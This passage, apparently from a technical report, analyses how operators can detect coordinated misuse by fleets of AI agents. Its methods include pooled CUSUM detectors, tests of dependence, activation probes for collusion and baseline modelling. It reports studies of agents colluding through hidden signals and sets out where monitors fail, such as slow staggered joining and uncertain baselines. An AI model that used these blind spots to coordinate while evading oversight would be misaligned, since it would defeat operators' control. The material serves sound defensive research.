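The boundary is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as the number of agents grows without limit, and a fleet of 10,000 is too small for its figures to be reliable. If ten agents each score 2.1 higher, the number of scores above any threshold from 3 to 4.3 exceeds the count expected from a normal fleet by only about half a standard deviation, which is too little to notice. Even if the ten score 3 higher, there is only about a 64% chance that any of them scores above 4.3, and an 8% chance that some normal agent does.

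The times in the table are therefore too short. When 10 of 10,000 streams rise by 0.4, the boundary gives a delay of about 29 steps, but higher criticism took about 70 in Gong and colleagues' simulation. (Their table labels the rise *r*, but its results for *r* = 1 match Chan's for a rise of one standard deviation.) If the same ratio held for the example fleet, ten participants would go unnoticed for about 1,100 hours instead of 460. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that actual delays approach the limit slowly. Their proof covers only monitoring periods much shorter than ln *N*, which is 9.2 steps for 10,000 streams. The evidence that the method works over longer periods comes from simulations.

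The boundary still marks a change in what the operator can achieve. Gong and colleagues simulated a case in which about 16 of 10,000 streams rise by about 0.2, for which the theoretical delay is 100 steps. When the delay is well below 100 steps, it grows in proportion to the time between false alarms, so an alarm carries almost no information. Beyond 100 steps, the operator can make false alarms much rarer by accepting a slightly longer delay, as with an ordinary CUSUM.

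### Chan's three domains

The boundary concerns group size and signal strength. Chan added the false-alarm requirement and found that the shortest possible delay follows one of three rules, depending on how many agents take part. The table gives the approximate dividing lines between these rules for the example fleet, with an average run length *γ* of 10,000 hours.

| Number of participants | In the example fleet | Shortest possible delay as the fleet grows |
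|---|---|---|
| More than √(*N* ln *γ*) | More than about 300 | One step |
| Between ln *γ* and √(*N* ln *γ*) | About 9 to 300 | Proportional to ln *N* |
| Fewer than ln *γ* | Fewer than about 9 | Roughly proportional to ln *γ* / *k* |

The first rule assumes that each participant's rise stays the same as the fleet grows. If 300 agents each score 1 higher, the total immediately rises by three standard deviations, but if they each score only 0.1 higher, it rises by 0.3 standard deviations and detection takes much longer.

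For medium-sized groups, the delay is the detection boundary converted into time. The table of hours above uses this conversion. If the operator also requires extremely rare false alarms, the constant in front of ln *N* increases.

For the smallest groups, the delay is Lorden's formula divided by the number of participants, *k*. Huang (2023) proved in *Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood* that the shortest delay approaches ln *γ* / (*kI*), where *I* is the information per observation in one affected stream. This is as fast as if the operator had known which agents were taking part, because when false alarms must be extremely rare, ruling one out takes so much evidence that identifying the group adds relatively little.

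Real fleets are unlikely to benefit from this. Huang's result requires ln *γ* to be much larger than *k* ln *N*. For a single participant in the example fleet, *k* ln *N* is already 9.2, while a run length of a century gives an ln *γ* of only 13.7. The middle rule therefore better describes small groups in a fleet of this size, and not knowing which agents are involved makes detection much harder.

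### Wrong baselines and staggered starts

These results assume that the agents are independent. Tartakovsky and Spivak prove that mixture procedures can remain close to optimal for dependent streams, even ones whose behaviour changes over time, if the operator knows the form of the dependence.

The operator also has to know the baselines precisely, because pooling magnifies errors in them. If every agent's true average is 0.01 above the assumed one, the total rises by a full standard deviation, as much as if 1,000 agents had started scoring 0.1 higher. Higher criticism also depends on the shape of the baseline distribution. On a bell curve, 0.135% of scores exceed 3. If the real figure were 0.3%, about 30 normal agents would exceed 3 every hour, roughly the count that led to the detection of the group of 100 in the earlier example.

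Most of these methods assume that all the participants start at about the same time. The mixture procedure, for instance, tests one starting time for the whole group. Mei's sum doesn't need this assumption, because each CUSUM estimates its own starting time. Xie and Siegmund note that these separate estimates make the sum less efficient when streams change together but could help when they don't.

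Chan tested a staggered start, in which 100 streams changed one after another, one per step, and measured the delay from the first change. When each stream rose by 0.5, Mei's sum took 20.7 steps to detect the change and Chan's score took 20.7 or 23, depending on its setting. When each rose by 1.3, Mei's sum took 10 steps and Chan's score about 8. A staggered start removes much of the mixture method's advantage for weak signals, but doesn't make it fail.

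A detector tuned for a sudden start can take much longer to catch a gradual one. In the hard case of the example fleet, 1,000 agents start scoring 0.1 higher at the same time, and a CUSUM on the total with one false alarm every 31 days takes about 10 hours to detect them. If ten agents join each hour instead, the total's average doesn't reach the detector's allowance of 0.5 until hour 50. The alarm would typically come after two to three days, when more than half of the agents had joined.

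Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, distinguish between one change that reaches many streams, perhaps after short delays, and separate changes in separate streams. For an operator who only wants to know when the first agent changes, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes a simple rule of running a CUSUM on each stream and stopping at the first alarm. That rule again does not combine evidence across streams. *Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection for Seismic Tremors* (2019) instead estimates how much later the signal reaches each sensor, aligns the records and combines them, which worked better than waiting for the first alarm when the signals were weak. Those delays are consistent because the speed of seismic waves between sensors depends on the ground, but agents that join a job whenever they happen to read a message have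 no regular delay to estimate.

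## How can coordination be told apart from coincidence?

Suppose two agents each flip a fair coin every hour, and their coins always match. Each agent gets about as many heads as tails, so no test of one agent's average will find anything wrong. A test of agreement finds the link within hours, because two independent coins have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten times in a row. The detectors described so far look for a rise in some measurement, but when agents coordinate, each agent's measurements can stay normal while the dependence between the agents' measurements changes.

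### Measuring dependence

The simplest measure of dependence is covariance, the average product of two agents' deviations from their own means. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which is 1 for the matching coins and 0 for independent ones. Correlation can miss relationships that don't follow a straight line. *Mutual information* picks up any dependence between two agents:

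*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) ln( *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) )

The sum covers every combination of outcomes and compares how often each occurs with how often it would occur if the agents were independent. The matching coins both show heads half the time, instead of a quarter, and the same is true of tails, so their mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69. This is also the information per observation for a detector that looks for the link, so we can use it in Lorden's formula to find the delay. With one false alarm per 10,000 hours, the delay is 9.2/0.69, or about 13 flips.

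That figure applies if the operator already suspects these two agents. The example fleet has 49,995,000 pairs, so to keep the whole search to about one false alarm per 10,000 hours, the operator has to give each pair's detector a run length of 500 billion hours. The natural logarithm of that number is 26.9, so the search takes almost three times as long. The table applies the formula to the coins and to bell-curve scores with correlation *ρ*, whose mutual information is −½ ln(1 − *ρ*²).

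| Link between two agents | Information per hour | Delay, one suspected pair | Delay, searching all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching coins | 0.69 | 13 hours | 39 hours |
| Correlation 0.5 | 0.14 | 64 hours | 8 days |
| Correlation 0.3 | 0.047 | 8 days | 24 days |
| Correlation 0.1 | 0.005 | 11 weeks | 32 weeks |

Testing agents in pairs can also miss a link entirely. Suppose a third agent shows heads exactly when the first two agents' coins differ. Any two of the three agents look independent, but the number of heads among all three is always even. To find such links, the operator would have to test about 167 billion groups of three.

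### Grouping by shared servers, acts and targets

Coordinated attackers usually share something, such as a server that sends them orders. Defenders can use this to avoid testing every pair. *BotSniffer* (Gu, Zhang and Lee, 2008) did so to find botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers (bots) under one operator's control. At the time, many botnets received orders through chat servers.

BotSniffer groups computers by the server they connect to. When several computers in a group send messages at the same time, it compares every pair of messages by the two-letter sequences they share. If more than half of the pairs are similar, the messages count as evidence of a botnet. Otherwise, they count as evidence against one. BotSniffer adds up the evidence with a sequential probability ratio test, like the one Thatte and colleagues used.

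Gu and colleagues assumed that two unconnected people send similar messages 15% of the time. If bots do so 80% of the time, the chance that at least three of the six pairs formed by four computers match is 98% for bots and 4.7% for unconnected people. One such crowd is therefore about 21 times as likely with bots as with unconnected people, and two are over 400 times as likely. The researchers' settings require a ratio of 198, so two crowds are enough. The calculation is optimistic because it treats the six pairs as independent, but if one message resembles two others, those two probably resemble each other.

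BotSniffer found all eight botnets in the tests, some of which were recordings of real botnets and others run in the researchers' laboratory. On 189 days of ordinary chat traffic, it wrongly flagged 11 of 6,848 servers. All 11 errors came from an extra method for networks with only one infected computer, which examines the messages that computer receives, and none came from comparing computers in a group. One error occurred when several people in a chat channel sent rows of "@" signs at about the same time.

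A botnet can escape this grouping by using many servers, or none. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) therefore groups computers by how they communicate instead of where they connect. It describes each computer's traffic to a destination with 52 numbers recording the distributions of connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. Separately, it groups computers by suspicious acts, such as scanning the same ports or downloading the same program. A computer becomes a suspect if its traffic group overlaps with one of its activity groups, or if it belongs to groups for two different kinds of act.

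The second grouping removes many coincidences. In ten days of traffic at a university college, the monitor logged up to 8,270 suspicious acts a day, but these formed at most five groups. On the worst day, BotMiner wrongly flagged 9 of 871 computers. The researchers report that it detected botnets of several designs, including two without a central server. For one botnet, they had only the chat traffic and assumed that a monitor would have detected the scanning.

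Social networks face the same problem with fake accounts. Beutel and colleagues built CopyCatch (2013) at Facebook to find groups of accounts that liked the same pages at nearly the same times. SynchroTrap (Cao and colleagues, 2014) measures how much two accounts' actions overlap in target and time, then groups similar accounts. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns.

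These methods work because repeated coincidences are rare. Suppose two unconnected agents in the example fleet have a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on the same target in the same hour. If one match were enough to link a pair, about 50,000 unconnected pairs would be linked. If matches are independent, three of them have a probability of one in a billion, so requiring three reduces the expected number of unconnected pairs linked to 0.05.

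Unusual behaviour is weaker evidence of coordination than shared targets and timing. In *NOD*, Abdollahi, Asadi and Ricci (2026) searched 89 million login attempts from 77,886 addresses for signs of coordination. They described each address by its number of attempts, usernames and target computers, and twice selected the addresses with the most unusual combinations, which left 72. The method uses the covariance between these three features, not between addresses, so an address can be extreme without coordinating with any other. The 72 addresses also averaged about 222,000 attempts each, which is not low-rate activity. Abdollahi and colleagues intend the list as a guide to what analysts should investigate, and it is more convincing as a guide than as evidence of coordination.

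### Copies of one model act alike

BotSniffer and BotMiner separate bots from people. Gu and colleagues argued that bots behave alike because they are programs following the same instructions, while people using a normal service rarely respond in the same way at the same time. In a fleet of AI agents, however, the innocent members are also programs. Two copies of one model with similar tasks may search for the same phrase, open the same file and make the same mistake without communicating. If this raises the chance of a match from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, requiring three matches will again link about 50,000 innocent pairs.

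One remedy is to measure how often isolated agents agree. The operator gives copies of the same model the same tasks, with no means of communication, and counts only agreement above their rate as evidence of coordination. This removes the false alarms, but coordination is still harder to detect when copies often agree anyway. If isolated copies agree on 95% of decisions, a pair that agrees on every decision adds only ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, to the evidence of coordination per decision. Detection then takes about 180 decisions, compared with 13 for the coins. The method also requires that the isolated copies have no way to communicate, which was supposed to be true of the 1,200 OpenAI agents.

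The operator can also reassign tasks often and at random. If two agents stay correlated through many reassignments, a shared task can't be the cause. But this test only works on agents that persist across tasks, and it would miss agents that switch partners to coordinate with whoever is working on the same problem.

Better evidence of coordination is that one agent's messages influence what another agent does. If agent A writes to agent B, the operator can test whether A's message and B's earlier actions together predict B's next action better than B's earlier actions alone. A common cause can still produce the same result, since a deadline might prompt A to write and B to hurry. Delaying some messages at random would distinguish these cases, because B's response would also be delayed if the message caused it, but not if the deadline did. This only works on channels that the operator knows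 about and controls, and it slows down legitimate teamwork.

### Looking for a division of labour

Agents that coordinate may divide up their work, whereas copies that act alike without coordinating duplicate it. If ten agents each pick one of ten files at random, the chance that they pick ten different files is about 1 in 2,800, and it is even smaller if they are copies with the same favourite file. Coordination was detectable in this way in the SSH attack that Haugsness described, because the addresses took turns working through an alphabetical list of usernames.

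Investigators of human cartels look for similar patterns. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews methods for finding companies that rig bids for public contracts. In one study it cites, the distribution of bids and the way companies took turns reliably separated rigged contracts from competitive ones.

BotMiner would miss a botnet whose bots divide the work completely. Gu and colleagues excluded botnets whose operator gives every bot a different command through a different channel, because such bots share neither actions nor traffic patterns. Division of labour among AI agents can also be innocent, since many companies use a coordinating program that gives each agent a different part of a job. Whoever monitors the agents would have to account for assigned differences before treating any others as suspicious.

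*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether agents develop a division of labour by themselves. In each group, ten GPT-4.1 agents proposed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. They couldn't exchange messages or see each other's guesses, and they didn't know the size of the group. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so the group benefits when its members respond differently.

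One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group's error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do. If *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t* and *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess, measured from an equal share of the target, the test computes

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁), with the sum taken over all agents *k*

A positive *S* means that the group as a whole carries information about its future that its members, taken one at a time, do not. But *S* can be negative even when the agents coordinate, because if several agents carry the same information, the sum counts it several times.

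To find out what chance would produce, Riedl shuffled the records in two ways. Swapping guesses between agents removes any lasting role an agent has. Shifting each agent's record in time keeps that agent's habits but breaks its alignment with the others. An operator could apply both shuffles to a real fleet's records without running any new agents.

Only about 3.5% of the 600 groups passed the test at the 5% significance level, which is fewer than chance should produce. But when Riedl combined the results of all the groups, the evidence of coordination was strong (p < 10⁻¹⁶). The test can therefore show that such groups tend to coordinate, but it can rarely identify a particular group that does. This limits its use for monitoring, because a monitor usually has only one fleet to judge. The combined result is also reliable only if the shuffled records are an accurate baseline, because a slight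 bias would add up over 600 groups.

A third of the groups received only the rules of the game. In another third, each agent also had a persona with an occupation and personality. In the final third, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Lasting differences between agents were most common in this last condition. It was also the only condition in which the guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

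Stable roles therefore don't prove that agents are in contact. Riedl's agents adjusted to each other through shared feedback, so an operator searching for a secret channel between them would have found nothing. In a company's fleet, a shared test result or a public error log could provide the same kind of feedback.

### Audits for collusion

Proof of contact would not show whether the contact is harmful. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem, and argue that the line between useful cooperation and collusion depends on context that current detection methods handle poorly. Competition authorities deal with it by automatically screening prices and bids for suspicious patterns, then having investigators examine the flagged cases in depth.

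Researchers have also begun to build audits for AI agents. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system called Colosseum, which measures collusion by regret, or how far an outcome falls short of the best one available. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) describes an audit by Tailor (2025) that runs fixed groups of agents repeatedly and combines several tests of their text. Repetition makes coincidences easier to rule out, but the operator of a live fleet usually sees each situation only once.

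### Reading the agents' internal states

An operator with access to the models themselves can examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, July 2026) presents a detector called AcMAS, which averages the activations of normal agents and flags any agent whose activations point in a sufficiently different direction. The tests used simulated teams of 8 to 80 agents, in which attackers compromised up to 40% of the members with disguised instructions, false tool results or corrupted memories. AcMAS reached F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.95 and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of normal agents. In the example fleet, that would be 400 to 700 false flags at every check. AcMAS also evaluates each agent separately, so it can detect compromised agents but does not detect dependence between them.

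Rose and colleagues combined evidence across agents to detect collusion. They trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, on simulated committees where some members had instructions to collude. They tested the probes on blackjack games in which colluding players passed on card counts through public signals. For each of four models, the best way of combining the probe scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A Claude Sonnet model given the transcripts and examples from the probes' training data caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

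In these experiments, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested this possibility with 2,500 simulated committee discussions, in which three to eight copies of the model Qwen3-14B debated for four rounds and then voted. Some agents received the instruction but refused to collude, and others used a private channel for an honest purpose. The table shows the share of each group that a reconstruction of AcMAS flagged.

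| Agents | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Agents that received the same instruction and refused | 85% |
| Agents that coordinated for an honest purpose | 76% |
| Agents with no special instruction | 19% |

The probe from Rose and colleagues did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46 (chance is 0.5). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers and honest coordinators among its negative examples. It caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote and raised false alarms in 1% of the other discussions. But when they removed the instruction and private messages from the model's context, the probe's AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

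The timing of a test can also inflate its results. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Monitors that read the public discussion had little evidence before the vote, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had argued for the option in public.

To isolate the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices still separated colluders from refusers after the researchers removed the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.73. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version caught 45% of attempts. Its worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, because it responded more to private agreement than to a hidden purpose.

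The probes may be more useful when the goal doesn't appear in any text the operator can read. In another experiment, the researchers trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and gave every agent the same honest instructions. The probe with the 86% detection rate had an AUROC of 0.995 at separating these agents from others trained on honest coordination. But at its original alarm threshold, it also flagged 21% of the discussions with honestly trained agents, so the threshold would need recalibration.

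All of these colluders learned their goal from an instruction or from training on colluders' replies. Rose and colleagues' probes worked only partly in settings where collusion arose without instruction. In one such setting, agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a monitor that reads text would miss almost all of them. In a different set of uninstructed cases, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, but a simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly.

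## Can the normal behaviour of AI agents be modelled well enough?

Every detector described so far compares behaviour with a baseline, so an error in the baseline can make any of them fail. The example fleet has an ideal baseline: independent scores, a mean of exactly 0, and no change from month to month. Real agents may meet none of these conditions.

### When agents' scores rise and fall together

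If a popular software tool breaks, thousands of agents may retry it in the same hour, and all their suspicion scores may rise. When every pair of *N* agents has a correlation of *ρ*, and each score has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the total is

*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

The bracket equals 1 for independent agents and about 101 for 10,000 agents with a correlation of only 0.01. This is why the total's standard deviation rises tenfold, as mentioned in the first section. An operator who didn't know about the correlation and set an alarm at 400, expecting one false alarm every 3.6 years, would get one about every three hours.

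Dividing *N* by the bracket gives the *effective number* of agents, which is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally steady. Here it is about 99. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.01, even a million agents give less information about a shift in their average than 100 independent agents would.

In the hard case, where 1,000 agents each score 0.1 higher, the total now rises by a tenth of a standard deviation instead of a full standard deviation. A CUSUM with one false alarm per 10,000 hours then takes about 600 hours to detect the attack, compared with 15 hours for independent agents. The delay is even longer if the shared fluctuations last for several hours.

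Correlation can also be easy to overlook. If the fleet consists of 100 teams of 100 agents, with a correlation of 0.5 between teammates and none between teams, the effective number is 198. But an operator who checked random pairs of agents would find teammates only 1% of the time, and might conclude that the agents were independent. Even a slight correlation matters more in a large fleet. The correlation between login attempts at Berkeley nearly tripled the variance in batches of 100. In a fleet of 10,000, the same correlation would multiply the variance by 181.

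One remedy is to subtract the fleet's median score from every agent's score each hour. This removes anything that affects all agents equally, and the operator can then use a method such as higher criticism to look for a few agents that still stand out. However, subtracting the median also removes most of the signal from an attack that involves most of the fleet. Some of the correlation would also remain, because a broken tool affects only the agents that use it.

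Network researchers learned in the 1990s that the assumption of independence can fail badly. They had often modelled traffic as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. Pooling makes such traffic steadier, because relative fluctuations shrink to a tenth when there are a hundred times as many events. In *Wide Area Traffic*, Paxson and Floyd (1995) tested the model on 24 recordings. Remote logins and file-transfer sessions fitted it well within each hour, probably because each one usually began with a different person deciding to use the network.

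Connections that machines started did not fit the model, because timers triggered many of them and the arrival of one news item could set off a chain of others. Even the packets within a remote login, which mostly came from someone typing, arrived in bursts. One version of the model predicted that 2% of the gaps between packets would be longer than a second, but over 15% were. Paxson and Floyd found that pooling many logins did not smooth out these bursts the way the model predicts.

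AI agents probably behave more like the machines than the people. Scheduled jobs start on the hour, and one agent may launch ten others. If the same pattern holds for agents, the number of tasks people assign will be a steadier baseline than the number of actions agents take.

### When the mean is only roughly known

A radio receiver can look for a weak transmitter by measuring the total power on a channel and comparing it with the power of the background noise. If the receiver's designers know the noise power exactly, the receiver can find any steady signal, however weak, by measuring for long enough. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, showed that this is no longer true when the noise power is uncertain. If it could be up to *r* times higher or lower than its nominal value, the receiver can't reliably detect a signal whose power, as a multiple of the nominal noise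 power, is below

*r* − 1/*r*

They called this limit the *SNR wall*, after the signal-to-noise ratio. When *r* is 1.26, the signal's power must be at least 47% of the noise power for it to be detectable. Below the wall, a channel with strong noise and no transmitter can have the same total power as one with weak noise and a transmitter, so measuring for longer doesn't distinguish them. *BCI-Walls* (2022) applies the same formula to devices that people control with brain signals, to check whether a signal is detectable at all.

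The example fleet has a similar wall if the operator knows the mean score only to within 0.05. The table shows how many hours of scores the operator must average to detect a rise affecting every agent, with a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a miss. The last column gives the worst case if the true mean could be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Rise in the fleet's average score | Hours needed, mean known exactly | Hours needed, mean known to within 0.05 |
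|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22 | No length is enough |
| 0.05 | 1 | No length is enough |
| 0.10 | 1 | No length is enough |
| 0.101 | 1 | About 2,200 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 |

A rise of less than 0.05 is undetectable even if the true mean is 0, because the new average stays within the range that the operator has to accept as normal. Rises of up to 0.1 can also go undetected if the true mean was at the bottom of that range. This limit would hide the first attack on the example fleet, in which 1,000 agents score 0.5 higher, because the attack raises the fleet's average by only 0.05. Monitoring the total had revealed that attack within an hour or so.

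The wall doesn't apply if the mean is unknown but constant and the operator has records from before the attack. If the agents are independent, the average of a week's scores from the whole fleet has a standard error of 0.0008, so comparing one week with the next would reveal very small changes. But the wall still applies if the normal mean varies over time within the range, or if the attack had already started when the operator measured the baseline.

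Changing what a detector measures can replace one uncertainty with another. Some radio detectors examine how successive measurements are correlated, using a ratio that doesn't depend on the noise power. Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) proved in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* that such a detector still has a wall if the correlation within the noise is uncertain. Tests for coordination between agents have the same problem. If the correlation between innocent copies of a model can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3, depending on their tasks, a test of correlation alone can't reliably detect coordination that adds less than 0.1.

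### When normal behaviour changes

New models, new system prompts and new users can shift the baseline. If a model update raises every agent's average score by 0.02, the total rises by two standard deviations. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise of one standard deviation, and set to give one false alarm per 10,000 hours, would then raise a false alarm after about five hours.

Operators at least know when they install a new model, so they could give it to a random half of the fleet first and compare the two halves. With 5,000 independent agents in each half, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 0.004 after a day, so a shift of 0.02 would be clear. Anything that affected both halves equally, such as a broken tool, would cancel out. Operators could then correct the baseline before updating the rest.

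Operators don't know in advance when users will start asking for different things, so they usually use a moving baseline. But the baseline can rise along with a slow attack and hide it, as it can with a slowly building flood. Suppose the operator compares each hourly total with the average of the previous 24, and one more agent joins a harmful job every hour, scoring 0.5 higher from then on. The total stays only about 0.06 standard deviations above the moving baseline, far below the CUSUM's allowance of 0.5. After six weeks, about 1,000 agents have joined, and the detector has probably raised no alarm.

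*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for monitoring a predictive model, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The method is meant to adapt to harmless changes but not to harmful ones. If a hospital starts to treat younger patients, the inputs change but the relationship between age and risk does not, so an alarm may be unnecessary. If a new microbe makes children severely ill, that relationship has changed and the model's predictions become unsafe.

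The method scores how wrong each prediction was and ranks that score among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. As in the e-detector, a gambler bets that the ranks are not evenly spread, but this gambler starts with one dollar and receives no more. If the alarm goes off when the gambler has $100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. To adapt to new inputs, the method gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble them. If young patients become twice as common, each earlier young patient counts twice as much relative to the others. A second gambler bets only on changes in the inputs, and the method starts adjusting the weights when that gambler wins. If only the first gambler wins, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

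In a test on medical spending data, only the unweighted version raised unnecessary alarms after a harmless change in the inputs. When the relationship changed, the weighted version detected it after an average of 116 to 190 cases in three data sets, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier sequential test. The unweighted version was equally fast, so the benefit of the weights is fewer unnecessary alarms.

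An operator of AI agents could treat the assigned task as the input and the suspicion score as the outcome. The method would then adjust its weights when the mix of tasks changed, and raise an alarm when agents began to handle the same kind of task differently. But a harmless model update also changes how agents handle tasks, so it could trigger an alarm, and an attack whose tasks look ordinary could pass as a new mix. The guarantee also requires that, once the overall mix of past cases is known, their order doesn't help predict the next case. Agents that respond to each other's messages would probably violate this condition, which Prinster and colleagues added after finding a counterexample to their original theorem. The published tests used tables and images with known correct answers, not records of agents.

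### Why anomaly detection disappointed in network security

By 2010, researchers had published extensively on detecting network attacks with machine learning, but few operators used these methods. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why the same techniques had worked so much better for filtering spam and recommending products. Their main answer was that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its examples, while an anomaly detector has to recognise things unlike any it has seen. To do so, it needs a nearly complete description of normal behaviour, and normal network traffic varies enormously.

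Mistakes also do more harm in security. A shopper can ignore a poor recommendation, but an analyst may spend hours on a false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Even when a detector correctly flags something unusual, the analyst must still work out whether it is an attack or a new kind of legitimate use. Sommer and Paxson added that researchers lacked good public data for testing their detectors.

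All of these problems could affect the monitoring of AI agents, whose work is more varied than network traffic. To make anomaly detection work despite them, Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow target, understand the attack, and find a measurement that the attack is bound to affect. The rate of failed logins at Berkeley and the gap between connection requests and replies both fit that advice.

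A baseline can be stable without following a textbook distribution. The gaps between packets in remote logins fitted a Poisson process badly, but for gaps longer than a tenth of a second, their distribution at one site closely matched one measured earlier at another site. Paxson and Floyd took this as strong evidence that the pattern came from how people type, whatever network they use. An operator could measure such a distribution once and use it directly.

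For AI agents, a good candidate is an event that should almost never happen. Suppose normal agents attempt a forbidden connection about once an hour across the whole example fleet. If those attempts are independent, ten or more in an hour would occur by chance about once in a thousand years. Even if a new model doubled the normal rate, an alarm set at ten would go off falsely only about once in two and a half years. The operator can therefore tolerate a 100% error in this baseline, whereas an error of 0.05 in the average suspicion score was enough to hide 1,000 agents. The alarm should count different agents rather than attempts, since one agent stuck in a loop could make ten attempts by itself. However, it would detect only attacks that need the forbidden connection.

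### When almost every session is innocent

A detector can have an accurate baseline and still produce mostly false alarms. If a share *p* of sessions belongs to an attack, and the detector flags a fraction *d* of those and a fraction *f* of innocent ones, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flagged session belongs to the attack:

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If one session in 100,000 belongs to a campaign, a detector that flags 99% of campaign sessions and 1% of harmless ones will be right in only about one alarm in a thousand. Among ten million sessions, it would flag 99 of the 100 campaign sessions, but also almost 100,000 harmless ones. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. The activation monitor from the first section flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions, so even if it caught every attack, only about one alarm in 560 would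 be right.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from two intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusive record and has a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are right. If it catches only 70% of intrusive records at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still right. But at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are right, even if it catches every intrusive record. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit these systems far more than missed attacks do. He had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system whose alarms were wrong half the time.

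Combining evidence can overcome a low base rate if the false alarms are independent. Suppose that one account in 100,000 takes part in a campaign, and the operator acts only when the same detector flags three of an account's sessions in a row. If false alarms are independent, an innocent account has a one in a million chance of three flags, and about 91% of the accounts that reach three are guilty. But some innocent users, such as security researchers, set off the detector repeatedly. If each false alarm on an account gives its next session a 30% chance of another, only about 1% of the accounts that reach three flags are guilty.

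Monitoring a total also reduces the problem because it requires far fewer tests. The example fleet produces 87.6 million individual scores a year but only 8,760 hourly totals. If there is one attack a year, which the total always detects, and one false alarm every 3.6 years, about 78% of alarms are right. That figure depends on the total having the baseline the operator expects. With a correlation of 0.01, there would be thousands of false alarms for every real one.

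### What is known about AI agents' baselines

Some public measurements show how much one agent varies when it repeats a task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which agents answered questions that require several searches. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.0 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model. If ten runs produce two sequences, between 44% and 80% of the pairs of runs match exactly, depending on how the runs are split between the two. With four sequences, the range is 18% to 47%. Unconnected copies of a model working on the same task can therefore take identical sequences of actions very often.

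*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs with four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent, with an average of 2.3 different sequences, compared with 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how much a fleet's behaviour varies as well as its average. When a model used at most two different sequences on a task, 82% to 87% of its answers were correct, compared with 41% to 65% when it used four or more. Task difficulty explains part of this link, so a batch of hard tasks may make the whole fleet look erratic even if the agents are working normally. Consistency did not always mean correctness, since models that were consistent on hard tasks were wrong in 52 of 61 cases.

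These experiments give a lower limit on the variation in a real fleet. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* used 19 tasks and ten simulated tools that always give the same reply to the same request, so any variation came from the model. In ordinary use, search results and files also change. The models in the larger experiment are also at least about a year old, and nobody has shown that the figures hold for their successors.

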